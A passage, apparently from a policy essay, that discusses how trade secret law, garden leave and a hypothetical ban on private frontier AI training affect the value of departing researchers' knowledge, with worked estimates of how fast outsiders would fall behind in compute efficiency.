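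Trade secret law suits this kind of move fairly well, because the recipes it protects are valuable for months, while the judgement it leaves researchers free to use may be valuable for years. A company that hired researchers for their judgement would also have less to fear from a lawsuit, though it might have to wait for results. Meta took about nine months to rebuild its training methods, even with its recruits and resources, and a start-up would first have to find a data centre.

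Researchers become moderately less valuable during time away from frontier work. After a year's garden leave, a researcher's recipes would be three to six times less efficient than the latest ones if g is between 3 and 6, but a good employer could bring the researcher up to date within weeks. Someone who lived on savings for three years would need more help and would have missed many of the experiments that colleagues learned from. They would probably still be worth hiring, but on less generous terms.

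Outsiders would find it harder to catch up if the project had banned private frontier training (form C). Suppose the project's methods improved threefold each year, while those of outsiders, with fewer chips and no news from inside, improved 1.8-fold. Outsiders would need 2.8 times as much compute to match the project after two years, and nearly eight times as much after four. By then the refusers' old secrets would have lost most of their value, even without a court order. Their judgement would still be useful for smaller models and for checking the government's claims about its own models.
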